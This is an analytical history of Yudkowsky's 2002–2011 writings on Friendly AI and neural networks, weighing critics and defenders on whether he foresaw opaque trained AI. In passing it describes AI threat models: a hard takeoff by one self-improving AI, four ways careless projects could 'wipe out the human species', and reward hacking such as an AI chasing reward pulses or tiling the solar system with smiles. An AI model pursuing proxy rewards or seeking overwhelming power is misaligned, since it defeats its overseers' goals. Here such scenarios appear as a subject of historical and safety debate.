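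Computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that this picture left out reinforcement learning, which he considered fundamental to intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earn more. The institute had based its analysis on Bayesian reasoning, or updating beliefs by the rules of probability. Hibbard replied that reasoning must grow out of learning and could not produce intelligence by itself.

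If Hibbard was right, an AI's values depend on what its owners choose to reward. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. He thought corporations would teach their AIs to value profit, and governments would teach theirs to value political and military power. He did not think the *Guidelines* would prevent this, because they contained words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without strict definitions. Yudkowsky had trusted the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules.

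Yudkowsky had already considered rewards and decided against them. In the FAQ he noted that an AI given automatic pulses of positive feedback might start choosing its actions to get more pulses. He proposed treating failure as evidence instead. When an action does not lead to its goal, the AI becomes less confident that such actions work. It still learns from experience, but it has no separate reward to pursue.

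One defender of the *Guidelines* said they were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values, which leaves the question of who supplies the first ones. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised Yudkowsky's book, suggested that a key disagreement was about how quickly the Singularity would develop. Speed matters because a slow rise would give rich organisations time to take over a breakthrough, while in a takeoff lasting hours the original programmers' choices might determine the outcome.

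Hibbard expected the first powerful AIs to learn their values from rewards and to run on enormously expensive machines, though he did not predict that nobody would understand them. His expectations are closer to the AI industry of 2026 than a small team's seed AI is. He posted his critique to two mailing lists and the institute replied, so by 2003 it had heard from at least one critic who expected powerful AI to depend on learning and large budgets.

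## 2002 to 2006: from building the first AI to warning about opaque methods

While Hibbard argued that powerful AI would learn its values from rewards, the institute kept to its plan to build a seed AI. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky wrote about how a team like his could succeed and how others might succeed without knowing what they were doing.

### A mind in five levels

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the theory behind the plan. He described intelligence as a large system of specialised, interdependent processes and divided it into five levels. The lowest is code. Above it are the sensory modalities, such as vision, which each handle one kind of input. The mind draws concepts from what the modalities supply, combines concepts into thoughts, and uses sequences of thoughts to deliberate about problems.

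Yudkowsky was slightly more modest about this theory than about the last one. In May 2000 he had announced that the theory of general intelligence "has arrived". In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he joked that everyone was waiting for science to "cough up" such a theory and called the paper the institute's "shot at the problem".

If intelligence has this many different parts, a builder has to get each of them working with the rest. The opaque route then looks hard, because a simple learning rule applied to a mass of identical units would have to produce all that specialisation by itself. But it doesn't look impossible, because the paper's main example of a general intelligence was the human mind, which evolution produced without understanding it.

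In a passage of the paper that one reader copied into a reply, Yudkowsky also complained that programming languages handled parallel software badly, meaning programs that do many things at once. He expected this to be one of the greatest challenges. It is a serious worry for people who must write the parts of a mind and coordinate them, but less of a problem for people who train neural networks, because a network's arithmetic divides easily among many processors.

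The paper was not printed until 2007, and by then Yudkowsky's views had changed. He recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he had thought he was writing about AI, but was really writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. The paper is therefore good evidence of what he believed in 2002, but its printing date does not show that he still believed it in 2007.

### A few brilliant people

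In *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer*, an essay for people who hoped to join the work, Yudkowsky expected a few brilliant people with a deep theory to be enough. If he was right, a small charity could build a general AI before a rich company did. But that does not rule out a large team succeeding without such a theory.

In 2006 Yudkowsky still doubted that money could replace such people, at least for work on Friendly AI. He thought that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for it, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the result would probably be "a mess of false solutions". He wanted multi-year grants for unproven young scientists who had become interested on their own, and he thought they would have to start training years before anyone urgently needed them.

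All of this concerns Friendliness. In 2001 he had allowed that an evolutionary project with ten times its rivals' money and hardware might build an AI first, and he does not retract that in the 2006 passage. Money might still be enough to build an AI even if it could not buy a theory of Friendliness.

### Four ways to wipe out the human species

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) is mainly about what a Friendly AI should aim for. Yudkowsky's answer was, roughly, whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The institute still meant to build this AI itself. He pictured the institute finding the money and the people, solving the technical problems and setting a superintelligence in motion, "all before anyone else throws something together" that could only improve itself.

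The essay says more about those other people than its subject would suggest. Near the beginning, Yudkowsky compared Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species" and listed four ways to do it:

- Researchers try things until they find a few that work, without necessarily knowing why, and tack them together into a program that improves itself.
- They build a system that changes itself partly by chance and keeps no fixed target, as in directed evolution.
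- They have a theory good enough to keep the target fixed through every rewrite, but do not understand the target well enough to choose a safe one.
- They use brute force. As computers get faster, people who are searching blindly need less brilliance.

Only the third way requires a proper theory of intelligence. So in 2004 Yudkowsky thought people could build a world-ending AI without understanding it, which means he did not hold the strongest form of the understanding claim. He had also become harsher about directed evolution. Three years earlier he thought it would "probably work out okay" with enough precautions, but now he used it as an example of how to kill everyone.

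The list gives less support to defenders who want to show that the Institute made a forecast. The third way produces a designed AI with the wrong goal, so an AI can be unsafe without being opaque. Someone could therefore predict that unsafe AI would come first without predicting how it would be built.

He came closer to giving odds when he wrote about "meddling dabblers", people who build AI without appreciating the danger. He thought any one of them was unlikely to succeed, but there was "a plentiful supply of dabblers" and faster computers kept making the job easier. If each dabbler has a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent with 200 dabblers (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and about 5 per cent with five. Later in the same essay he wrote that only "a handful of AI projects" might currently dabble. He may have expected the handful to grow, but it is unclear from the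 essay which number he had in mind.

Two other sentences look like forecasts. In one, answering a question about al-Qaeda programmers, he wrote that academic and corporate researchers were "far more likely to do it first". He meant that well-meaning researchers were more likely than terrorists to build a disastrous AI first. He did not compare either group with his own institute, so he was not conceding that others would build AI before it did.

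The other sentence is better evidence. He told readers who wanted to debate what a Friendly AI would decide that "currently the Earth is scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". The smiley faces come from his example of a programmer who rewards an AI using pictures of smiling people, and the AI learns the wrong lesson and fills the solar system with tiny molecular smiles. By the sentence test, this is a default scenario, and the AI in it learned its goal from examples.

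This sentence is weak evidence of what he expected, though, because it is a joke in a passage about something else, and he used reward buttons and paperclips in the same way, as stand-ins for whatever a careless project might produce. Still, it is the closest he came in these years to saying that the wrong kind of AI would arrive first unless somebody prevented it.

His own AI would have learned from experience too. He thought anyone who tried to write the necessary program with ordinary programming skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and he expected the programmers to choose reinforcement criteria and training games. The safe and careless projects both involve learning, but they differ in whether the builders understand the goals the system has learned.

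### The argument of the 2006 chapter

"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" is the text that best supports the defenders. Yudkowsky (2006) finished a draft in August 2006, and Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published it two years later as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The wording of the passage on neural networks is almost identical in both versions.

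The chapter starts from a result in the theory of computation that no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design one bridge and show that it will carry thirty tons without having to predict how much weight any possible structure would bear.

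Near the end, Yudkowsky applied this standard to the AI techniques of the day:

1. Neural networks are opaque, and nobody can easily make them readable.
2. Evolutionary programming relies on chance, so the code it produces does not exactly preserve the target its makers had in mind.
3. Friendly AI, as he proposed it, has to improve itself over and over while keeping precisely the same target.
4. The most powerful techniques therefore have "basic incompatibilities" with Friendly AI.

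The third step requires precision because small errors accumulate. If each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the target, the target has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred. Yudkowsky, who had written in 2001 that evolution would make Friendliness "substantially more difficult", now called evolutionary programming "intrinsically unsuited" to it.

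The argument is less complete for neural networks. Yudkowsky explained how evolution loses a target, but he objected to networks only because people cannot read them. The argument therefore needs another premise, that people who cannot find the target in a network cannot check whether a rewritten version still has it. The third step also does not apply to a network that never rewrites itself.

The chapter does give a reason to distrust even a network that stays as it is. Yudkowsky retold a story about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on their test photographs but failed when the army tried it. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, but considered this type of failure a real concern for anyone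 who builds neural networks. He compared the tank network to Hibbard's proposal to have machines learn what makes people happy, and Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply.

These objections are about safety. Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks and evolutionary programming had "grown in power" over the decades, and he would have had more reason to object if they had become even more powerful.

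### The nightmare scenario

Yudkowsky compared the field's position to the Y2K problem. Early programmers stored years as two digits, which worked until 2000 approached and their successors had to make expensive repairs. Similarly, the inventors of neural networks had not been thinking about Friendly AI. He did not believe anyone could invent Friendliness at the moment it was needed and add it to a finished design.

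The scenario is a nightmare because anyone can combine the field's mature, public techniques into a dangerous AI, while people who want a Friendly one must redo thirty years of work. Careless projects therefore start far ahead of careful ones.

An earlier passage describes how researchers might build a dangerous AI. They accumulate algorithms that work, much as natural selection accumulates useful mutations, until they have an intelligent program that none of them deeply understands. They believe it will be friendly, with as little reason as earlier researchers had for believing that their programs would be intelligent. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from wrongly believing that they could build a friendly AI. He did not think ignorance alone was deadly, because people who know they cannot make an AI friendly can choose not to build it.

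This is a good description of building AI without understanding it, but it only partly fits today's systems. He imagined many algorithms working together, whereas most of a large neural network's ability comes from training one system on a lot of data.

### How likely he thought it was

He called piling up algorithms "one path" to catastrophe and asked readers to imagine that the researchers succeed. He introduced the other passage as "the nightmare scenario". Neither passage contains a probability or a word such as "likely".

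He did not say whether designed or opaque AI was more likely to come first, although he judged other likelihoods in the chapter. He thought a sharp jump in machine intelligence was more likely than not, though he refused to give narrow confidence intervals, and he thought it very unlikely that people would scan and upgrade a human brain before somebody built an AI.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky criticized the founders of AI research for writing in 1955 that a summer's work *can* bring a significant advance. He called this a real mistake because it was a specific guess about how hard the problem was, and said he would not have objected to *might*. By his own standard, the nightmare scenario is a "might". It would not have been a mistake if neural networks had failed, so he cannot claim full credit for a prediction now that they have succeeded.

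He repeated his 2001 argument that faster computers make AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly, which implies that an AI nobody understands becomes more likely every year. But he did not say how likely such an AI was in 2006, or when it would become more likely than a designed one.

### Passages that point towards design

A few passages in the chapter sound more like the understanding claim. Yudkowsky wrote that some early researchers had expected a layered neural network trained by backpropagation, still the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, to be "intelligent". He compared their wishful thinking to alchemy because they could not explain why the procedure should produce intelligence. He was criticising their reasons for expecting success, which could be bad even if the method worked. The next paragraph is the one in which researchers succeed without understanding.

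In the draft's conclusion, Yudkowsky predicted that it would "prove easier to build a 747 from scratch" than to scale up a bird or fit it with jet engines. The bird stands for the human brain, so he was comparing AI with efforts to make people smarter, though a reader in 2026 could easily mistake the sentence for a bet against scaling up neural networks. The version that Bostrom and Cirkovic printed has no such sentence in its conclusion, but it still predicts that humanity will take the AI route.

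The same comparison appears earlier in the draft, where it gives critics stronger evidence. Yudkowsky argued there that people who did not understand flight could not enlarge a bird into an airliner. If the same holds for intelligence, people cannot scale up what they do not understand. He was still writing about brains, but the reasoning would apply equally to an artificial network, and he did not explain why it wouldn't.

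His strategy also depended on a designed AI coming first. He expected a sharp jump, so he concluded that the first AI had to be Friendly and that somebody had to get it right on the first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He must have thought this was possible, but he presented it as a task that people could fail.

The chapter ends with Yudkowsky's demand that people create AI as "the exact application of an exact art", after which "maybe" they can win. Winning means building a Friendly AI, which he thought possible only if intelligence stopped being a mystery. He set no such condition for building an AI that was not Friendly.

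## 2007 and 2008: the essays on neural networks

After drafting his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky wrote regularly for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. Most of the quotations that critics and defenders now cite come from five of his essays there. He had warned in the chapter of a nightmare scenario in which powerful opaque methods succeed, but in the essays he mostly asked whether people had any good reason to expect neural networks to think.

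### Thirty years without success

In a 2007 essay on originality, Yudkowsky complained that people who try to think "outside the box" all propose the same idea. His example from AI was neural networks, which outsiders kept recommending as a revolution because they "work just like the human brain". He pointed out that the revolution was three decades old and added, "Still no general intelligence." He was mocking a habit of thought and could have used any other stale idea to do it, but the remark also encourages readers to count those thirty years against neural networks. By the sentence test, he was criticizing a rival method without estimating its chances of success.

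He returned to the subject on 17 November 2008, in an essay on the supposed choice between logical AI and *connectionism*, the movement to build AI from neural networks. He thought connectionism's publicists had left out the mathematics, so he explained it. The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. It cannot learn even "exclusive or", which is yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

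If the weights are *a* and *b*, and the machine also adds a constant *c*, then answering yes when only one input is on requires *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *c* > 0. Answering no when neither or both are on requires *c* ≤ 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 0. Adding the two "yes" conditions gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0, but adding the two "no" conditions gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* ≤ 0, so no choice of weights works.

More layers do not help if every layer only multiplies and adds, because together they do no more than a single layer could. Layers that respond in a nonlinear way do help, but for years nobody knew how to train them. Backpropagation solved this. It works backwards from the output, calculating how much a tiny change in each weight *w* would change the error *E*, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

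*w* (new) = *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. People took seventeen years to come up with the idea. Yudkowsky wrote that if he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed three days at most. He argued that since such a simple idea took so long, people could not use AI being thirty years away as a reason to put off work on Friendliness.

Yudkowsky admired backpropagation. He thought it involved deeper mathematics than logical AI, and he said it worked well on a wide class of practical problems. He objected to the argument that neural networks would succeed because logical AI had failed. He called this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, after an alchemist who coats lead in lemon glazing because gold is also yellow. He argued that ten thousand failures do not show what will work. Neural networks had also been "failing" for thirty years, and he said that this alone supported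 no particular conclusion either.

That famous remark is therefore not a prediction. In the same essay, he did predict that symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. He wrote nothing as definite about neural networks.

He also called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logical system. More of a network's computation happens on the computer, where he could examine it, whereas a logical system depends on what its human operators choose to type in. This weakens defenders' claim that he objected to neural networks mainly because nobody could understand them. He had made that objection in 2006, but here he thought networks compared well with the main alternative.

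### Resemblance to the brain

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, from earlier that year, Yudkowsky (2008) criticized the argument that a neural network will think because it is like a brain. He wrote that the network's "neurons" resemble real ones about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that earthworms have neurons too.

He contrasted the network with a computer chip that adds. The chip's makers understand addition well enough to prove that the transistors will perform it, and they can give the proof to someone who has never seen an abacus. If the chip makes 2 + 2 equal 5, they can look for the mistake. People who build a complicated network and wait for intelligence to emerge have nowhere to look if it doesn't, because the resemblance was their only reason to expect success.

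Yudkowsky (2008), in *Failure By Analogy*, proposed testing arguments by analogy by asking how shocked the person making the argument would have a right to be if its conclusion turned out to be false. Astronomers would have a right to be shocked if Mercury moved out to the orbit of Mars, because they predict its path from a theory they have checked to many decimal places. Someone who expects house prices to keep rising because they haven't fallen for twenty years would not. Yudkowsky thought the comparison between neural networks and the brain was even weaker than most analogies, since a mind is complex and the people making the comparison knew little about how one works. In a sequel, *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he criticised people who recommend a method by praising whatever it resembles.

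These arguments are sound whether or not neural networks work, so they predict nothing. In two places, though, Yudkowsky seems to go further.

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky compared building a neural network and expecting it to think with building a computer shaped like a little person and hoping it will walk. He allowed an exception if the network was as similar to a human brain as human brains are to one another. A critic on LessWrong took this to mean that nothing less similar could be intelligent, and objected that a machine can share one ability with the brain without sharing much else. Yudkowsky made the same point a few months later, when he wrote that an airplane would fly just as well if birds had never existed. So he more likely meant that only a very close copy of the brain would justify concluding that a machine will think because the brain does.

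In the other passage, which is harder to excuse, Yudkowsky challenged network builders to explain, without mentioning the brain, how their algorithm would produce intelligence. Then he wrote that "no one would succeed in designing Artificial Intelligence unless they could answer it". This is the understanding claim, stated without qualification, and the leading systems of 2026 count heavily against it. A defender could repeat that a training procedure, not people, builds those systems, but Yudkowsky was addressing people who already had a neural network, and he plainly meant the sentence to apply to them.

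Some readers complained at the time that he was attacking a position nobody held. He replied by naming Artificial Development, a company that had raised millions of dollars and whose plans sounded to him like "neurovoodoo". He also told one of them that he had "nothing but respect" for researchers who knew that gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in backpropagation, was good for some things and not others. So he did not think all neural-network research was foolish, but he did not say whether gradient descent was good for building general intelligence.

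### How to build a mind without understanding it

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (7 December 2008), Yudkowsky recalled talking to a man who loved neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person and cannot make a network work better, and said that not knowing how your AI works "is not good".

That remark could be about either safety or capability. The man then said that intelligence was too hard to understand, so people would have to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky answered that even if they could, they would have no grounds to expect a good result, and the AI might "go out and slaughter orphans". This answer is about safety, and it assumes for the sake of argument that the method works.

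When the man suggested copying the brain neuron by neuron, Yudkowsky gave a different answer. He said it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. A builder needs the concept of lift, the upward force of air on a wing, to see how something unlike a bird could fly. This comparison is about capability, because the danger in it is that the machine will never leave the ground. He had used the Wright brothers in the same way in *Failure By Analogy*, writing that they calculated in advance that their airplane would fly, while inventors who copied flapping wings had failed.

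A LessWrong critic replied with the example of the Montgolfier brothers, who saw that fabric floats above a fire and built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke, not heat, made it rise. The critic added that people may need many observations and working devices before anyone can find a theory of lift. This is a good answer, because Yudkowsky compared builders who understand lift with builders who know only that birds fly, and most inventors know something in between. His comparison of intelligence with flight is also an analogy, so it might also fail.

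He then listed five proposals for building AI without knowing exactly how intelligence works.

| Proposal | Why its supporters expect it to work | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the most advanced neural-network algorithms on it | The brain shows that this much computing power is enough | He did not grant that it would work |
| Wait for the Internet to become huge and complex | The brain is huge and complex too | He did not grant that it would work |
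| Type in an enormous number of common-sense facts | Computers seem stupid because they lack common sense | He did not grant that it would work |
| Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts | The brain is the only intelligent thing we know | It will work eventually, with enough resources |
| Evolve an AI | Evolution produced the brain | It will work eventually, though perhaps only on a computer the size of the Moon |

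Yudkowsky wrote that the belief behind all five, that people can build AI without this understanding, was "not necessarily false". He therefore rejected the strongest form of the understanding claim in the essay where he argued for it at most length. But he accepted that only two methods could succeed, and said they might take an extremely long time. He did not include large neural networks or the Internet waking up.

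The supercomputer proposal is the closest of the five to how companies build AI today, but you can estimate from the speed of a brain only how much computing power it takes to run one. Training a network takes far more, because the computer has to run it over and over while adjusting its weights. One defender on LessWrong suggested that Yudkowsky doubted only the idea of running a fixed algorithm on a bigger network, not the idea of training a network until it acquires algorithms of its own. That is unlikely, because Yudkowsky had written three weeks earlier that a large share of neural-network algorithms learn by following a slope towards better performance, so "the most advanced available" ones would naturally include training.

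The rest of the essay is milder than the list. Yudkowsky again compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised things they could do with acid because they had no theory of atoms and molecules. Once scientists had that insight, the work became much easier. Without insight, he wrote, people are still cleverer than evolution, but everything becomes "difficult and tedious and annoying". He also argued that people without insight usually have no right to hope for success, because they lack the knowledge that would justify it.

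The essay makes two claims, one about difficulty and one about what people are entitled to expect. The first is at least partly right, since researchers spent decades on neural networks before they got impressive results. The second is weaker than it looks. If a system has made fewer errors every time its builders enlarged it, they have some reason to expect the next enlargement to help, even without a theory. Yudkowsky would probably have grouped this argument with the one about house prices.

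Readers raised both problems long before the recent successes. Hanson commented that some systems may be a mass of details, which people can master only by mastering the details. He thought the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. When LessWrong later reposted the essay in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand but that work better than the alternatives. The reader thought Yudkowsky was entitled to his research preferences but had overstated them as certainties.

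Yudkowsky also argued that intelligence only seems impenetrable because people mistake their own ignorance for a property of the thing they are studying. The success of neural networks does not refute this, because people can build something before they understand it and come to understand it later. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, still defends the idea, partly by noting that many people once thought chemistry and physics could never explain life.

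### The later dispute

Years later, LessWrong readers went back over these essays to decide whether Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks. One critic collected the harshest passages and proposed a fair test, which was to ask how likely someone who expected neural networks to succeed would be to write each passage, compared with someone who expected them to fail. The critic thought the person who expected failure would be far more likely to write them.

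The test works, but it must also include an author who considered networks one unpromising method among many and had no firm expectation. In an invented example, an author who expects failure has a 30 per cent chance of writing a particular hostile sentence, an undecided author has an 18 per cent chance, and an author who expects success has a 2 per cent chance. The sentence is then 15 times as likely to be written by an author who expects failure as by one who expects success. But if all three started out equally likely, the probabilities after reading the sentence are 60 per cent for expecting failure, 36 per cent for being undecided and 4 per cent for expecting success. The quotations can therefore rule out that Yudkowsky saw the success coming, but this does not prove that he predicted failure.

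The critic relied especially on a comment in which Yudkowsky wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." He was replying to someone posting as Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer whose book with Seymour Papert had shown the limits of the Perceptron. Minsky had sided with neither symbolic AI nor neural networks in his 1991 article *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, so a person could have a low opinion of neural networks without favoring symbolic AI.

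A defender answered that the remark was too brief to be strong evidence, since it is unclear what being a fan of neurons meant in 2008. The critic pointed out that Yudkowsky referred to his other posts, which suggests a general opinion. The rest of Yudkowsky's reply also supports the critic, because he was discussing what networks could do and did not mention safety. The commenter had claimed that even networks with many layers cannot tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several. Yudkowsky replied that it would not be surprising if nobody had trained a network to do this, because most networks detected local features and the task was global.

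The same defender argued that Yudkowsky was making fun of shallow enthusiasm, and cited the twenty-neuron robot, which Yudkowsky had praised in the essay of 17 November for learning to run in about a minute. Another critic replied, correctly, that Yudkowsky liked the robot because its builders understood it. Yudkowsky wrote that its network bore almost no resemblance to those trained by backpropagation. His praise shows that he did not object to the word "neuron", but it does not show that he expected trained networks to succeed.

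The critic who made this reply then overstated the case in the opposite direction, claiming that Yudkowsky believed general AI could come *only* from an architecture that people understood, either copied closely from the brain or built with logic. Yudkowsky had written that evolution would eventually work, and evolution doesn't require anyone to understand the architecture.

The defender also said that the neural networks of 2007 did not lead directly to today's systems, because researchers still had to find better architectures and wait for faster computers. If everyone had been repeating "we need faster computers" instead, the defender thought, the advice would have looked good in hindsight. This argument helps defend the 2007 essay but not the list of December 2008, where Yudkowsky considered neural networks together with a much faster computer and still refused to say that they would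 work. The defender eventually conceded that the essays are evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of which methods would work, though not necessarily of which could be made safe. The first critic agreed that this had been the main point.

Another defender thought it significant that, when the man in the conversation praised neural networks, Yudkowsky did not deny that they solve problems and complained only about the lack of understanding. This is accurate about the start of the conversation but leaves out the flying machine a few lines later.

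A third defender made the usual argument that Yudkowsky never denied that networks could work and objected mainly on grounds of safety. The defender added that almost everyone misjudged the timing, because even enthusiasts in 2008 could show little more than success at reading handwritten digits. The essays support the first claim, since Yudkowsky never says in them that neural networks cannot produce general intelligence. They don't support the claim that safety was his main objection, because he mentions it in the lesson about backpropagation and the remark about orphans but spends far more words on whether anyone had reason to expect a network to think. The state of the field explains why his doubts were common at the time, but it doesn't make them warnings about safety.

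### Neither side's label

The claim about understanding does not fit the defenders' label of a safety requirement. If somebody built an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence, the warning about orphans would become more urgent, but the comparison with flight would be much weaker. Yudkowsky used both within a few lines, so the essay contains a safety requirement but is not only about safety.

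This view does not quite fit the critics' label either, because someone can hold it without expecting people to gain the necessary understanding before an opaque method succeeds. Yudkowsky told Hanson that timing was a separate question, and he gave no odds.

He came closest to forecasting that designed AI would come first in a comment under *Failure By Analogy*. The comment is probably his, since it refers back to the running robot. In it he grants that both uploading and "fully-understood-AGI" will arrive eventually if science continues, and asks which is likely to arrive first. He adds that people who improve their own brains might get there before either. The only AI he mentions is one that its builders fully understand, not a trained network that nobody understands. That omission is some evidence that he took designed AI for granted, as he had in 1999. But he was answering a reader who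 wanted to simulate a brain, so he may only have listed the alternatives that came up in the conversation.

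## 2008 to 2013: the debate with Robin Hanson and the institute's own papers

Yudkowsky wrote his later essays on neural networks during a long argument with Hanson on the same blog. It started in November 2008, and they resumed it in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later writing.

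Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single machine was likely to go through a hard takeoff (p. 235 of the volume). Hanson expected many people and machines to share the growth, and gave less than a 1 per cent chance to one hand-coded program suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful (p. 26). How people would build the first AI was a side issue, but both men had to assume something about it to argue about how the AI would grow.

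### Hand-coding or copying a brain

On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. He named two feasible approaches to machine intelligence, "direct hand-coding, based on a few big and lots of little insights" (p. 25), and brain emulation, which Yudkowsky had earlier called uploading. Hanson wrote that they disagreed "modestly" about which would succeed first. He favoured emulation, which he projected would take two to six decades, and said Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding (p. 26). In his printed reply, Yudkowsky pointed out only that Good had thought of the intelligence explosion first, and did not dispute the rest (p. 27).

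This is better evidence for the forecast than anything in the essays on neural networks. An emulated brain is opaque, because technicians could scan a brain and model its cells without learning how it thinks. So Yudkowsky had compared a method that needs insight into how thinking works with one that doesn't, and he apparently thought the former was more likely to arrive first. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013), an outside reader, similarly wrote that Hanson expected emulations, while Yudkowsky thought it more likely that people would construct an AI that then improves itself.

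But the estimate comes from Hanson, and Yudkowsky complained two weeks later that Hanson had misdescribed his positions (p. 276). "Hand-coded" is also ambiguous. Somebody has to write the program that trains a neural network, so today's systems count as hand-coded if the only alternative is copying a brain. On that reading, Yudkowsky's guess looks right so far, but it doesn't show whether he expected the makers to understand what they had made. Hanson did not list trained networks, though he wrote only that the feasible approaches "include" the two he named.

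### What programmers could build without understanding

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on 3 December 2008, when he described three ways in which AI might develop (pp. 273–275).

| What the programmers know | What they build | Yudkowsky's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks that work, with partial insight or none | A mind that thinks less well than they do but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, gains insight into intelligence and then shoots ahead. | "The major nightmare scenario" for an unFriendly AI |
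| Partial insight | A mind that performs a number of tasks very well but cannot handle rewriting itself. Researchers push it along, perhaps as far as average human ability, and it may already use huge amounts of hardware. | Less likely, but he knew of nothing that ruled it out |
| Strong insight into intelligence | A mind that modifies itself with provable precision | The only way he could see to make a Friendly AI |

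In the bottom row, he states the safety requirement as plainly as anywhere in his work. He didn't require the same understanding for an AI that merely works, since the programmers in the other two rows reach human-level AI with partial insight at best. Earlier that year he had written that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how their algorithm would produce intelligence. That claim is hard to reconcile with this list, unless partial insight counts as an explanation.

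Today's leading systems most closely resemble the middle row, because researchers with enormous amounts of hardware have made most of the progress. Yudkowsky wrote that this outcome "would count as a hit against me to some degree" (p. 275). The remark shows that he thought the outcome improbable, and it is valuable because he rarely said how much a wrong prediction would count against him.

He did not say which of the other two was more likely, but he ended the post by warning that "the easy, natural course is fatal" (p. 285). If only strong insight can produce a Friendly AI, the natural course must be one of the two rows without it, and he had already called the middle one less likely. So in 2008 he seems to have expected that, without a special effort, the first general AI would be a heap of tricks that its makers only partly understood.

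This helps the defenders more than the nightmare passage in the 2006 chapter, where he didn't say what would happen by default. But it isn't quite a prediction of neural networks. The programmers in the top row find the tricks themselves and write them into a program, which then rewrites its own code. They could probably explain what each trick does but not why the whole program thinks, so their AI falls somewhere between designed and opaque.

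In the same post, Yudkowsky asked who would trust "a giant messy undocumented neural network" (p. 283). The line is easy to misquote because he was referring to an uploaded human brain, and explaining why fast AIs might not want to employ one.

### A brain in a box in a basement

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky said that people at the institute "tend to visualize" (p. 436) "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. In this scenario, a small programming team, much like the hopeful AI teams of the day, gains some new deep insights and combines them with published ones. The team works in its basement for a while and writes an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself", and the intelligence explosion follows.

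He guessed that the team would need "about ten more" insights as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure that the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and he thought it was probably less than a hundred (p. 445). He argued partly from the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information. He took at least 90 per cent of it to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body. That seemed to him too little for a brain built on a thousand deep mathematical ideas (p. 444).

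The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't favor design as much as he seems to have thought. We would also expect a short genome if the brain were a fairly simple learning procedure that gets most of its ability from experience. People could copy that procedure by writing a short training program and giving it a lot of data.

His imagined AI would learn from data as well. Once the team had built it, it would very quickly absorb a lot of information from the Internet (pp. 453–454). The programmers would supply the architecture and the machine would find the knowledge, as in the designs he had sketched ten years earlier.

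Later in the evening, an audience member asked whether reaching the point where nobody can understand the software was the key to explosive growth. Hanson laughed and said that people already had plenty of such software (p. 459). Yudkowsky answered that it was "not really a key part of my visualization" (p. 460). He repeated his complaint about people who admire neural networks because nobody knows how they work, and added that, other things being equal, it is bad not to understand your own software. Although the question was about growth rather than which kind of AI would come first, it gave him an easy opening to say that an incomprehensible AI was the likely danger, and he did not say so.

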